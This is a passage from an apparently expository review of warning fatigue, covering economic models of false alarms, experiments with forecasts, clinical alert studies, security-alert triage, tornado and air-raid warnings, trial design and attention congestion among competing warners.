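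Bakshi and Pinker find that the prospect of false alarms leads either to long stretches of continuous warning or to more attacks when the warning level is low. Either can happen even when the defender is competent and not playing political games. They recommend that the defender be able to issue public warnings and deploy security forces independently. They also find, surprisingly, that a terrorist who is more often ready to strike may attack less often, and that making warnings more expensive to issue can make them more frequent.

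The mechanism depends on the public misinterpreting the absence of an attack after a warning. If people knew that a warning would always deter an attack, they would learn nothing about the warner from an uneventful week and would have no reason to lower their estimate of the warner. In practice, they can't tell whether the warning worked or there was never a plot, and a government that says it prevented an attack often can't publish the proof.

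*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) shows that an adversary's ability to wait may even help the defenders. In its model, an expert receives uncertain private evidence about whether an attack is possible and sends a decision maker a nonbinding warning, with no direct penalty for doing so. The adversary can damage the expert's credibility by delaying an attack so that the warning looks like a false alarm. This increases warning fatigue, but the risk to the expert's credibility also reduces the temptation to exaggerate. The expert's advice can then be closer to what the decision maker wants, which benefits both. Sometimes both also gain from the expert's ability to exaggerate, because it leads to more defensive action and more delay.

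### Lost belief and lost attention

Of these explanations for why people stop responding, only the worked example depends on listening taking effort. Roulston and Smith assume that compliance falls with false alarms, and they don't model the effort of listening. In Alizamir and colleagues' model, the stakeholder stops believing that the agency is accurate, and in Bakshi and Pinker's, the public mistakes a postponed attack for a false alarm. Both mechanisms would work just as well if listening took no effort. Dall'Ara does include this effort, but his audience knows the warner's rule, so it has nothing to learn from a run of false alarms.

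People can disregard alarms even when attention takes no effort and no learning is involved. In *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019), everyone knows how precise the authority's evidence is. But people also know that the authority has an incentive to order an evacuation even when the threat looks low, so they don't always obey. Better threat detection can remove this incentive if people know about the improvement. Making evacuation orders more expensive to issue can also remove it, whereas in Bakshi and Pinker's model a similar expense can lead to more warnings.

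A run of accurate alarms can restore an audience's belief in warnings if the audience is still paying attention. Once it has stopped, the warner needs to reach people some other way or make the messages easier to read. In the worked example, cutting the effort of reading from 5 to 2 lowers the required precision from 25% to 22%, which is just enough to bring back the audience that left after three false alarms, if it finds out that the messages are shorter.

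Many real cases probably fall between the two. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study an expert who advises a series of people, each of whom decides how much effort to put into following the advice. That effort depends on the expert's reputation and affects how much the outcome reveals about the advice. For example, patients may follow a treatment half-heartedly if their doctor has a poor reputation, which makes it hard to tell from their recovery whether the treatment was right.

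### A laboratory cost-loss game

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, measured how people respond to forecasts that turn out wrong. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game. In each round, a student could either risk losing 100 tokens or pay to avoid the risk, at a price of 25 tokens in some groups and 75 in others. The chance of the loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. One group at each price received no forecast. The others received the probability of the loss, a recommendation to pay or take the risk, or both. The recommendation always followed the cost-loss rule, and students knew that following it would earn them the most on average.

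The table shows how often students chose the better action given that round's probability.

| | No forecast | Recommendation | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection costs 75, better to protect | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Protection costs 75, better to take the risk | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Protection costs 25, better to take the risk | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Protection costs 25, better to protect | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |

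Without a forecast, the better choice is to take the risk when protection costs 75 and to pay for protection when it costs 25. Recommendations worked best when they agreed with this default. When the forecast favored the opposite choice, as warnings usually do, far more students followed it if it gave a probability than if it gave only a recommendation.

Bolton and Katok then tested whether the number of forecasts that had already proved wrong for a student predicted that student's later choices, using 18,000 decisions by the 180 students who received forecasts. Each wrong forecast made students less likely to follow the next one that advised departing from the default. Added together, their estimates imply that the odds fell by about 5% for students who saw probabilities and 9% for those who saw only recommendations. Wrong forecasts did not make students less likely to follow advice that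 agreed with the default. Bolton and Katok conclude that students who lose faith in a forecast do what they would have done without it, and that bare recommendations lose more credibility because they sound more certain than they are.

Students also became more likely to follow good advice as they gained experience over the rounds, after controlling for the number of wrong forecasts.

In a second study, with 118 students at another university and protection at 75, Bolton and Katok tested whether explaining how the recommendation is worked out helps. The explanation slightly reduced the effect of wrong forecasts but didn't significantly increase how often students chose the better action. Showing the probability again made them much more likely to protect themselves when they should.

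The result is weaker evidence about false alarms than the paper's title suggests, because the count of wrong forecasts includes missed losses as well as false alarms. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as one of the paper's benchmarks implies, about nine in ten wrong forecasts in the 75-token groups were missed losses and the rest were false alarms. The proportions were reversed in the 25-token groups, but there the default was to take protection, so false alarms mostly made students ignore an all-clear and protect themselves more. The experiment shows that people lose faith in forecasts that turn out wrong, but it does not isolate the villagers' response of ignoring a warning after too many false ones.

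The inattention trap could not arise in the game either, because students saw each forecast for free and, whichever action they chose, learned whether the loss would have occurred. They could keep judging the forecaster while ignoring its advice. A test of the trap would have to charge students to open each forecast and prevent those who declined from learning whether it had been right.

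## Why people stop responding to alarms in practice

Hospitals, security teams and weather services all complain of warning fatigue, but a drop in responses does not show why people have stopped responding. They may have decided that the alarms aren't worth the effort, stopped believing them, stopped noticing them or run out of time. The remedy depends on the cause. Sending fewer alarms helps people who have run out of time, but it won't get a response from people who think the remaining alarms are false.

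### Four explanations and their predictions

Under rational inattention, people know roughly how useful the alarms are and skip the ones that aren't worth the effort. Under loss of belief, each false alarm makes people think the next one is less likely to be true. Habituation is an automatic decline in response to anything that repeats, useful or not, as when people stop hearing a ticking clock. Under overload, more alarms arrive than people can sort in the time they have, so they miss useful alarms along with useless ones.

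| What changes | Rational inattention | Loss of belief | Habituation | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms become more precise | Response rises once people know | Response rises as people see more true alarms | No change | No change unless fewer arrive at once |
| More alarms, equally precise | No change while there is time for each | No change | Gradual fall | Immediate fall |
| More is at stake | Response rises | Response rises | Little change | Little change |
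| The alarm looks or sounds new | No change | No change | Response recovers, then falls again | No change |
| Each alarm takes less effort to read | Response rises | No change | No change | Response rises |

Rational inattention and overload are the hardest explanations to tell apart. A nurse who has time for five alarms an hour and hears ten must skip five either way. If she is rationally inattentive, she skips the five least useful, but if she is overloaded, she can't tell which those are and misses some she would have wanted to answer. A fair test therefore has to look at which alarms people skip as well as how many.

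The explanations can also work together. In the inattention trap, for example, loss of belief leads people to stop reading.

### Reminders in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared overload and habituation (which they call desensitization) as explanations for alert fatigue. They studied three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders to give recommended care, such as a vaccination, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

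The share of reminders that clinicians accepted was 30% lower for each additional reminder they got per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the proportion of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that complex work and uninformative alerts together cause fatigue. But the 30% drop in acceptance would also make sense if clinicians had a fixed amount of time for reminders and spent it on the ones that mattered most. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. If she gets four and her acceptance rate is 30% lower, she acts on 0.56, almost as many as before. Nobody reviewed whether the skipped reminders were the right ones to skip, so the data can't show whether clinicians were choosing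 well or struggling to cope.

Clinicians' responses to repeated reminders look more like rational inattention. When they had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. A doctor who has already decided that a reminder doesn't suit a patient learns nothing by seeing it again, and can dismiss it without being tired of reminders in general.

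Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology, in which case they would learn more from the same alert. This explanation also fits rational inattention, while habituation and overload don't obviously explain the difference. But the comparison includes only 19 nurse practitioners, and even they accepted fewer than one drug alert in a hundred.

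To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. If repetition alone made people less responsive, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65 followed that pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the rest showed no clear trend.

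Six reminders are not many, and a typical clinician was already getting more than 4,000 a year. If clinicians had already grown used to the reminder box itself, they would have responded little to a new message from the start, leaving no decline to observe. The test is therefore stronger evidence against habituation to a particular message than against habituation to reminders in general. Ancker and colleagues also cite work by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

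The main weakness of the 30% result is that it compares different clinicians rather than the same clinician on quiet and busy days. Across clinicians, acceptance of reminders nearly doubled with each additional drug alert per visit, which is the opposite of what overload would produce. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take, explains this. A similar difference could account for part of the 30%.

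Two other studies that they cite also point to overload. When Baseman and colleagues sent out public health messages by email, fax or text, the odds of recalling a message's content were 41% lower for each additional message per week. They randomized the means of delivery but not the number of messages, so other differences between recipients may explain part of the result. Forgetting a message also isn't the same as failing to act on it. Miller and colleagues had experts judge which drug alerts clinicians had been wrong to override. The only factor linked to wrong overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time, a pattern that distinguishes overload from a sensible choice of what to skip.

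### A depression alert in Los Angeles

Murad (2021), in *Decline in Physicians’ Response to a Non-Interruptive Clinical Decision Support Alert*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about repetition. At UCLA's health system, many patients fill in a depression questionnaire before seeing the doctor. A score above 4 puts an alert in a side panel of the patient's electronic record, where the doctor can record a diagnosis, a referral or another response. The alert doesn't block the screen, so a doctor can ignore it without closing it.

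Murad analysed 55,649 visits to 418 doctors between September 2017 and February 2021. The table shows how often doctors used the alert, adjusted for differences among doctors and among patients.

| Guidance alerts of all kinds in the previous 90 days | Doctors used the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

Other alerts during the same visit had a much smaller effect. Doctors used the depression alert 35% of the time when it appeared alone, 31% when one other alert appeared and 30% when there were three or more. If overload at the moment of decision were the main cause, use should have fallen much further.

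The timing is also evidence against overload. The number of alerts per visit jumped in June 2019, when the health system added new ones, but use of the depression alert then declined gradually over many months. If people had too much to read, use should have dropped at once, whereas distrust and habituation take time to build up.

The depression alert was no less accurate than before, since the same questionnaire score still triggered it. Doctors must therefore have started treating it like the new alerts, which Murad describes as of mixed quality. They could have done this automatically or because they had lost faith in alerts generally. Rational inattention is a third possibility. Checking the side panel takes effort, so if it fills up with prompts of little use, a doctor may sensibly look at it less often and miss the depression alert too.

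Habituation alone can't explain why doctors ignore alerts, because they were still more likely to use one when the stakes were higher. Each additional point on the questionnaire raised the odds of using the alert by about 5%, so the odds were roughly twice as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 5. Murad recommends showing such figures prominently.

Most doctors were seeing more alerts after June 2019, but Murad's model doesn't adjust for the date of the visit. Anything else that gradually reduced use of the depression alert, such as its novelty wearing off, would therefore look like an effect of the other alerts.

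### Three seconds per alert

How long an alert stays open gives a rough idea of whether anyone reads it. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Staff took less than three seconds to close 67% of alerts about inpatients and 39% of those about outpatients.

The median clinician saw 12 of these alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total. If the alerts demanded only reading time, rational inattention could hardly explain why anyone would ignore one that might prevent serious harm. The Duke researchers suspect that the real burden is the interruption, because a clinician has to stop a task and then get back into it, but they didn't measure this.

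Staff kept patient safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for other alerts, which again suggests that people respond to the stakes. But safety alerts were rarer and more often required a typed answer, so novelty and typing time could explain some of the difference.

In a Duke study of a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, clinicians spent a median of 10 seconds on the alert in each of the first two months, then 6 seconds in the third month and afterwards. They may have stopped reading it properly, or they may have learned where to find the blood pressure and which box to tick. Viewing time levelled off, which fits learning slightly better than steadily growing habituation, but the study couldn't link viewing time to better or worse care.

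Alarms in an intensive care unit pose a different problem from twelve pop-ups a month. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from a US government patient safety site, cites a hospital whose monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. A nurse with two such patients would hear one about every four minutes. PSNet defines alert fatigue as desensitization caused by the number of alerts and worsened by the fact that most are unimportant. This definition combines habituation, overload and low precision, so a hospital that finds "alert fatigue" by this standard still doesn't know which of the three to treat.

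### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

Removing useless alerts is the most obvious remedy, and it is consistent with most explanations of why people stop responding. If people then respond more, it is hard to tell which explanation is right, because the removal both raises the share of alerts that are useful and reduces the total number.

Ancker and colleagues report that after Simpao and colleagues removed irrelevant drug alerts at a children's hospital, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. That could happen without any change in how pharmacists respond to alerts. Suppose they override 93 out of 100 alerts. If the hospital removes 50 of those 93 and pharmacists respond to the rest as before, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. To show that attention improved, a hospital would have to compare responses to the same alerts before and after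 the cut.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a larger cut at an academic medical centre. Staff had been receiving 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the volume by 75%, and acceptance improved. If the redesign kept every significant alert, precision would have risen from 8% to about 32%. Staff may therefore have sensibly regained trust in the alerts as they became more useful, or may simply have had fewer to get through. The improvement could also reflect the same arithmetic as at the children's hospital.

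A hospital can sometimes remove false alarms without losing true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for allergy alerts that conflict with evidence that the patient tolerates the drug. It warns that false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit, including true ones. Cutting repeat reminders for the same patient, as Ancker and colleagues suggest, has similar appeal, since a doctor who has already considered a reminder loses little by not seeing it again.

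PSNet also lists ranking alerts by severity, letting only the most serious ones interrupt, and tailoring them to the patient, but it finds no consensus on which works best. A programme in American veterans' hospitals that combined several of these ideas with training reduced the number of alerts only slightly. Part of the difficulty is legal. Software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they could be sued if a patient comes to harm without one, whereas they are unlikely to be sued for including an unnecessary one.

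The clinical evidence supports two claims fairly well. Clinicians respond to the stakes and to the information in an alert, so habituation alone doesn't explain why they ignore alerts. They also seem more likely to miss important alerts when many others compete for their attention, at least in some settings. It is plausible in all these studies that clinicians had stopped believing the alerts, but this is largely untested because the studies recorded what clinicians clicked, not how accurate they thought the alerts were.

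### Security analysts

Security teams face even lower precision. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If each alert took five minutes to check, an analyst would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to find one true alert.

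Whether ignoring most alerts is rational therefore depends on what a true alert is worth, which could differ between companies. The survey cites an average cost of $4.88 million for a data breach. If every true alert prevented a separate breach of that size, checking would be worthwhile at up to $488 per alert, and a company should hire more analysts. If only one true alert in a hundred prevented such a breach, the limit would fall to about $5, which wouldn't buy much of an analyst's time.

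Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign. A rationally inattentive analyst would skim by severity if it were a good guide to which alerts are true, but so would an overloaded one.

Severity is a weak guide to which alerts matter. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) tests it against risk-based alerting, which scores an alert partly by what else is happening around it. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day suggest an intruder. The method combines five signs: the severity level, many alerts close together, many different kinds of alert close together, rare kinds of alert, and alerts that don't recur on a regular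 schedule.

Uetz and colleagues measured each ranking by the chance that it puts a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72 across eight sets of alerts and did little better than guessing on three of them. The combined score averaged 0.92 on data the researchers hadn't used to choose its weights.

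In the hardest set, 44 true alerts were hidden among 9,142 false ones. An analyst with time to review only the top 10% would have found 43 of the 44 when ranking by the combined score, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity. With the combined score, nearly 5% of the reviewed alerts would have been true, ten times the share in the full set. But about 95% would still have been false, so an analyst who gives up after a long run of false alarms might still give up.

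Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users, but the method also did well on the one from a real company network. Its best version uses later alerts as well as earlier ones to score each alert, so analysts may have to wait about half an hour for a ranking. Using only earlier alerts makes the ranking noticeably worse.

No analysts took part, so the effect on fatigue is an assumption. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge this and call for user studies, noting that analysts who distrust the ranking may keep checking low-ranked alerts anyway. Ndichu and colleagues found the same gap across their field, where only a small minority of 87 core studies had evidence from working security teams. Good evidence shows that analysts receive more alerts than they can check, so overload is likely. We don't know whether they have also stopped believing the alerts or become habituated to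 them. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same number of alerts per shift, but a higher share of true alerts to one group, and comparing how carefully each group checks them.

### Tornado warnings

Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good test of whether false alarms lead people to stop responding to warnings, but studies have produced conflicting results.

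Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 onwards across areas of the United States. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

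The study's great strength is that it uses data on real casualties rather than answers to a questionnaire. But it has no data on whether anyone heard a warning or took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing, in how often tornadoes strike at night, or in other ways that a statistical model captures only partly.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) used a survey instead. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to report taking protective action, in line with the casualty figures. But a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents thought the ratio was.

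Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, also found no link between actual and perceived false alarm ratios, and residents generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. But neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. The four surveys covered 4,162 people, all in the southeastern United States.

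Both surveys depend on people's own accounts of what they did or would do. Reverse causation may also explain the surprising result about perceived false alarms. Someone who takes every warning seriously and spends an hour in the basement is more likely to notice and remember that no tornado came.

The findings don't fit well with loss of belief as an explanation. If false alarms reduce response by lowering people's estimate of precision, that estimate should be lower where false alarms are more common, and neither survey found that it was. Any link between false alarms and casualties would then have to come from something else, such as habituation or other differences between regions. The surveys may have found no difference partly because people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. A forecaster may count a warning as false when no tornado touches down in the warned area, while a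 household that saw a violent storm may think the warning was right.

Rational inattention is hard to test here, but sheltering clearly has a cost. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour. Forecasters issued those warnings for whole counties. Warnings that follow the storm's outline cover fewer people who are in no danger, so they take up less of people's time and are more precise for those who receive them.

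Forecasters can also reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a representative of the forecasters said their skill hadn't changed but they now used a higher threshold for issuing warnings. They were also missing more storms and giving less notice. Simmons told the newspaper he saw merit in reducing false alarms, because tornadoes were more likely to kill people in areas with more false alarms. If the surveys by Lim and colleagues are the better guide, the public has lost some warnings without becoming much more attentive to the rest.

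### Stated probabilities and shorter notice

Laboratory studies can vary the number of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the roads froze. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and the share of those recommendations that were false alarms differed between groups.

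People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, but slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice. When the advice included the probability of freezing, people followed it more often and made better decisions. In Bolton and Katok's study, students could pay to avoid a loss, and they too followed unwelcome advice far more often when they saw the probability behind it.

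Stating a probability helps if people have stopped believing warnings. When a warning gives a 40% chance of ice and no ice forms, the forecaster hasn't made a mistake, so people have less reason to distrust the next warning. They can also apply their own cost-loss threshold instead of the forecaster's. Adding a probability should do little for habituation, and it could worsen overload by giving people more to read. Participants in both experiments played games with little else to attend to, so the results are better evidence about belief than about how busy nurses or analysts respond to alarms.

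Telling people about the likely damage has worked less well. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment with real weather, in which some participants received standard warnings and others were also told what damage to expect. The extra information did not lead more people to change their behaviour. Warnings closer to the event produced a stronger response, which the researchers attribute to fear of an imminent threat.

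Even if people respond to stakes, the description of likely damage would not have helped if they already knew what a severe storm can do, which they may have. The effect of shorter notice could also reflect trust in the warning rather than fear, since forecasts generally become more reliable as the event approaches.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Air-raid alerts in wartime are frequent, and ignoring one can be fatal. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used smartphone location data to track how people moved after alerts in the first months of the full-scale war. Movement rose sharply after an alert, but this response weakened substantially as the war went on. They estimate that civilian casualties would have been about 8% to 15% lower had people kept responding as they did at the start.

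High stakes do not prevent warning fatigue, but phone location data don't show everything people do to protect themselves. Someone who now sleeps in an inner corridor or has moved closer to a shelter may barely move when the siren sounds. The casualty figures also depend on how well the researchers estimated what would have happened if people had responded differently.

All four explanations remain possible, though overload is the least likely, since an air-raid alert is simple and comes from a single source. People may have become used to the sound. They may have noticed that most alerts brought no strike near them and lowered their estimate of the danger. Or they may have understood the danger but decided that they couldn't spend hours of every week in a shelter while keeping a job and looking after children. Surveys would help to distinguish these explanations if they asked people how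 likely they thought a nearby strike was and compared the answers with what had happened locally.

### Warnings that backfire

People sometimes notice a warning and then do more of what it warns against. *Warning* (2026), in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, argues that this happens because a warning draws attention to behaviour that is usually rewarding, such as texting while driving, and because people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes.

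Its model predicts that a warning will backfire at first if people would hardly have thought of the behaviour without it. It also predicts that people will then choose the behaviour more often as they gain experience, provided that the chance of a loss is low. An experiment on risky clicks supported both main predictions, and two more experiments extended them to danger zones and misinformation.

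The second prediction resembles loss of belief, except that the warner never raised a false alarm. If a risky click does harm 5% of the time, someone who clicks ten times has a 60% chance of coming to no harm. The warning was correct, but each safe click makes it seem less important. In a record of ignored warnings, this would look like fatigue, even though the person read the warning. More precise alarms wouldn't solve the problem, because people are misled by how rarely the harm occurs. The experiments show that warnings can backfire, but not how often everyday warnings do.

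### Trials that mismeasure fatigue

Randomized trials could settle some of these disputes, but most aren't designed to. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithms that advise people. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they see more of the advice.

Trials of medical alerts often randomize by patient, so the same doctor sees alerts for some patients and not for others. If alerts are shown for half the patients, the doctor sees half as many false alarms as after a full launch and develops less fatigue. The trial therefore overstates how well the alert will work in use.

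In Wang and Baiocchi's model of fatigue, every mistaken recommendation a doctor sees reduces the influence of an algorithm's advice. Suppose the algorithm gives the right yes-or-no advice 75% of the time, and showing that advice initially makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it. With suitable parameter values, this effect falls in the long run by 5 points if doctors see all the advice and by 2.5 points if they see half.

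| | Increase in agreement with the advice | Increase in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 points | 5 points |
| In a trial that shows half the advice | 7.5 points | 3.75 points |
| After a full launch | 5 points | 2.5 points |

The trial would overstate the lasting benefit by half. (Correct decisions rise by only half as much as agreement because some of the advice that doctors adopt is wrong.)

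Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge" design that randomizes doctors instead of patients. Some doctors always see the advice, some never do, some start seeing it on staggered dates, and some stop on staggered dates. On any given date, comparing doctors who have just started with those who have seen the advice all along shows how repeated exposure has changed its effect. Comparing doctors who have just stopped with those who never started shows whether the advice has left them better or worse at deciding without it.

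The design needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing fatigue, it estimated the average benefit more accurately than randomizing each decision did, but only when fatigue was strong and the trial had more than about 5,800 decision-makers. Ancker and colleagues had 112 and Murad had 418. With fewer decision-makers, random differences between doctors outweigh the bias that the design removes, although randomizing each decision still gives no direct measure of fatigue.

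Even a large double-wedge trial would measure the decline but not explain it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing participants, since doctors might make worse decisions over time because they ignore the advice or because they follow it too readily. Their fatigue model assumes that only mistaken advice causes the decline, so it treats fatigue as loss of belief. To separate the explanations, a hospital would have to change one feature of its alerts at a time. It could restyle an alert without changing when it appears, which should restore the response only if clinicians have habituated to the alert. It could replace false alerts with true ones and keep the total the same, which should help if clinicians have lost belief or are rationally inattentive but not if they are overloaded.

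## Many warners sharing one audience

Other people's messages can make an audience pay less attention to a warner, even when the warner has done nothing wrong. At UCLA, doctors who had recently received many other alerts used the depression alert less, although its accuracy had not changed.

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe attention as a "rivalrous" resource, meaning that attention given to one task is unavailable for another. Sending a message uses the warner's own resources, but the audience has to spend time reading it, and other warners lose some of their readers. Kong and Konstan, in *The challenge of organizational bulk email systems*, describe the result in large organisations. Emailing everyone looks free to the sender, while working out who needs the message takes time, so employees end up reviewing messages that don't concern them.

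### Good warnings lost among bad ones

Suppose an audience gets 10 warnings a month, each about a different hazard, and 40% of them are true. As before, each message takes 5 units of effort to read, so the audience needs a precision of at least 25% for reading to be worthwhile. Each warning is worth an average of 15 to the audience, or 150 a month in total.

A second source now sends 10 more warnings, of which 5% are true. The audience can't tell the two sources apart, even after reading. It expects 4.5 true warnings out of 20, a precision of 22.5%. Acting on all 20 would lose the audience 50 a month, so it stops reading any of them, including those from the first source, which is as accurate as before.

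The audience would have tolerated seven of the weak warnings, which leave precision just above 25%, but an eighth takes it below. A single weak source would therefore do better to send seven warnings than ten. But if ten separate warners send one weak warning each, none of them can bring the audience back by staying silent alone, because three would have to stop together.

The good source could get the audience to read warnings again by raising its own precision from 40% to 45%. That might take expensive new instruments, and the audience would then read the weak warnings too.

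Recognisable sources solve the problem. If each message shows who sent it, the audience reads the ten good warnings, skips the others and gains 150 again. Even if checking the sender's name takes 1 unit of effort for each of the twenty messages, the audience still gains 130. The weak source then has a reason to imitate the good one's name or layout, so the labels have to be hard to fake.

### The economics of congestion

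Economists first worked out these effects for advertising. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, model many senders who can each send one message to the same reader. Senders differ in how much they gain from being read. The reader can't tell the messages apart in advance, so she opens some at random, and stops when the effort of opening one more equals the average benefit of a message. Senders keep joining until, for the last one,

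share of messages read × gain from being read = cost of sending.

Each extra message makes every other message less likely to be read, and its sender ignores this loss. The reader also ignores what senders lose when she stops reading.

For example, suppose 100 warners could write to an audience that reads 20 messages a month. The warner who benefits most from being read gains 10, and the gain falls evenly to zero for the hundredth warner. Sending a message costs 0.5. The next table shows what happens if someone adds a charge.

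| Charge per message | Messages sent | Share read | Warners' combined gain before the charge | Total paid in charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 25% | 80 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 40% | 125 | 75 |
| 7.5 | 20 | 100% | 170 | 150 |

The audience reads 20 messages in every case, but with the highest charge they come from the 20 warners with the most to gain, and nobody wastes money on unread messages. The combined gain more than doubles. Most of that gain goes to paying the charges, so the warners are worse off unless they get the money back. If the 150 paid in charges is shared equally among all 100 warners, none is worse off than with free access, including the 80 who no longer send anything.

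A tax on messages can sometimes benefit warners even if it isn't refunded. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, studies senders who choose which people to write to. He finds that the tax benefits every sender when sending is cheap and senders know enough about who would be interested. The tax shifts the work of screening from readers to senders, who know what is in their messages.

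Suppose a gale warner gains 10 if sailors read its message and 2 if farmers do, while a frost warner gains 10 from farmers and 2 from sailors. Each group reads only one message. If sending a message to a group costs 0.5, both warners write to both groups, each message has an even chance of being read, and each warner gains 5 on average after costs. If it costs 1.5, an even chance of gaining 2 no longer covers the cost, so each warner writes only to its main audience. Neither then competes with the other for readers, and each gains 8.5.

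In Anderson and de Palma's model, the reader has no fixed limit on how many messages she reads, so she can also respond to better messages by reading more. If the senders who gain most also have the most useful messages, a small charge for sending raises the average benefit of a message. She then opens more messages, which helps the senders who remain.

None of this applies while the audience has time to spare and there is no congestion, as in a village whose only warning comes from one siren. Falkinger (2008), in *Limited Attention as a Scarce Resource in Information-Rich Economies*, finds that a conventional economic equilibrium results in that case. Anderson and de Palma show that a small subsidy for sending is then the better policy, because senders overlook the benefit to readers.

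### Shouting to be heard

Warners can also compete by repeating themselves. In Anderson and de Palma (2010), in *Shouting to be heard in advertising*, each sender chooses how many copies of its message to send, and the reader needs to open only one. If the reader opens a share r of all messages, m copies get through with probability

1 − (1 − r)^m.

Suppose 20 warners each gain 10 from being read, sending a message costs 1, and the audience reads 20 messages. If every warner sends one message, all are read and each warner gains 9. If every warner sends four, the audience reads only a quarter of the 80 messages, so each warner has a 68% chance of being read and gains 2.8 on average. A warner that cut back to one message on its own would gain only 1.5, so they all keep sending too many.

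Raising the cost of each message to 3 stops warners from sending duplicates. Under Anderson and de Palma's formula, a second copy is never worth sending once the cost exceeds a quarter of the gain from being read. Each warner then sends one message, which is certain to be read, and gains 7, far more than before, even though it gets no refund.

In *Attention Economies*, Falkinger (2003) lets senders choose the strength of their signals. A sender's impact depends on that strength and on its audience's attentiveness, which is affected by everything the audience is exposed to. Each sender is too small to affect the total, so it takes attentiveness as given. Falkinger notes that even ideas everyone would value can disappear because stronger signals draw attention away. He also shows that when senders can reach more people, fewer senders may survive, although each person hears from more of them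 than before. By the same reasoning, a local flood warden could lose neighbours' attention to national channels that are now on every phone.

The best evidence on loudness comes from news, where outlets can measure how many people click on each story. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments. Robertson and colleagues found that each additional negative word in a headline raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. Berger paid German journalists for attracting attention, and they wrote more negative and emotional headlines. In a matched experiment, attention-grabbing headlines attracted more readers, who learned less. When Serra-Garcia gave similar incentives to American freelancers summarising scientific studies, their summaries got more clicks but were less informative.

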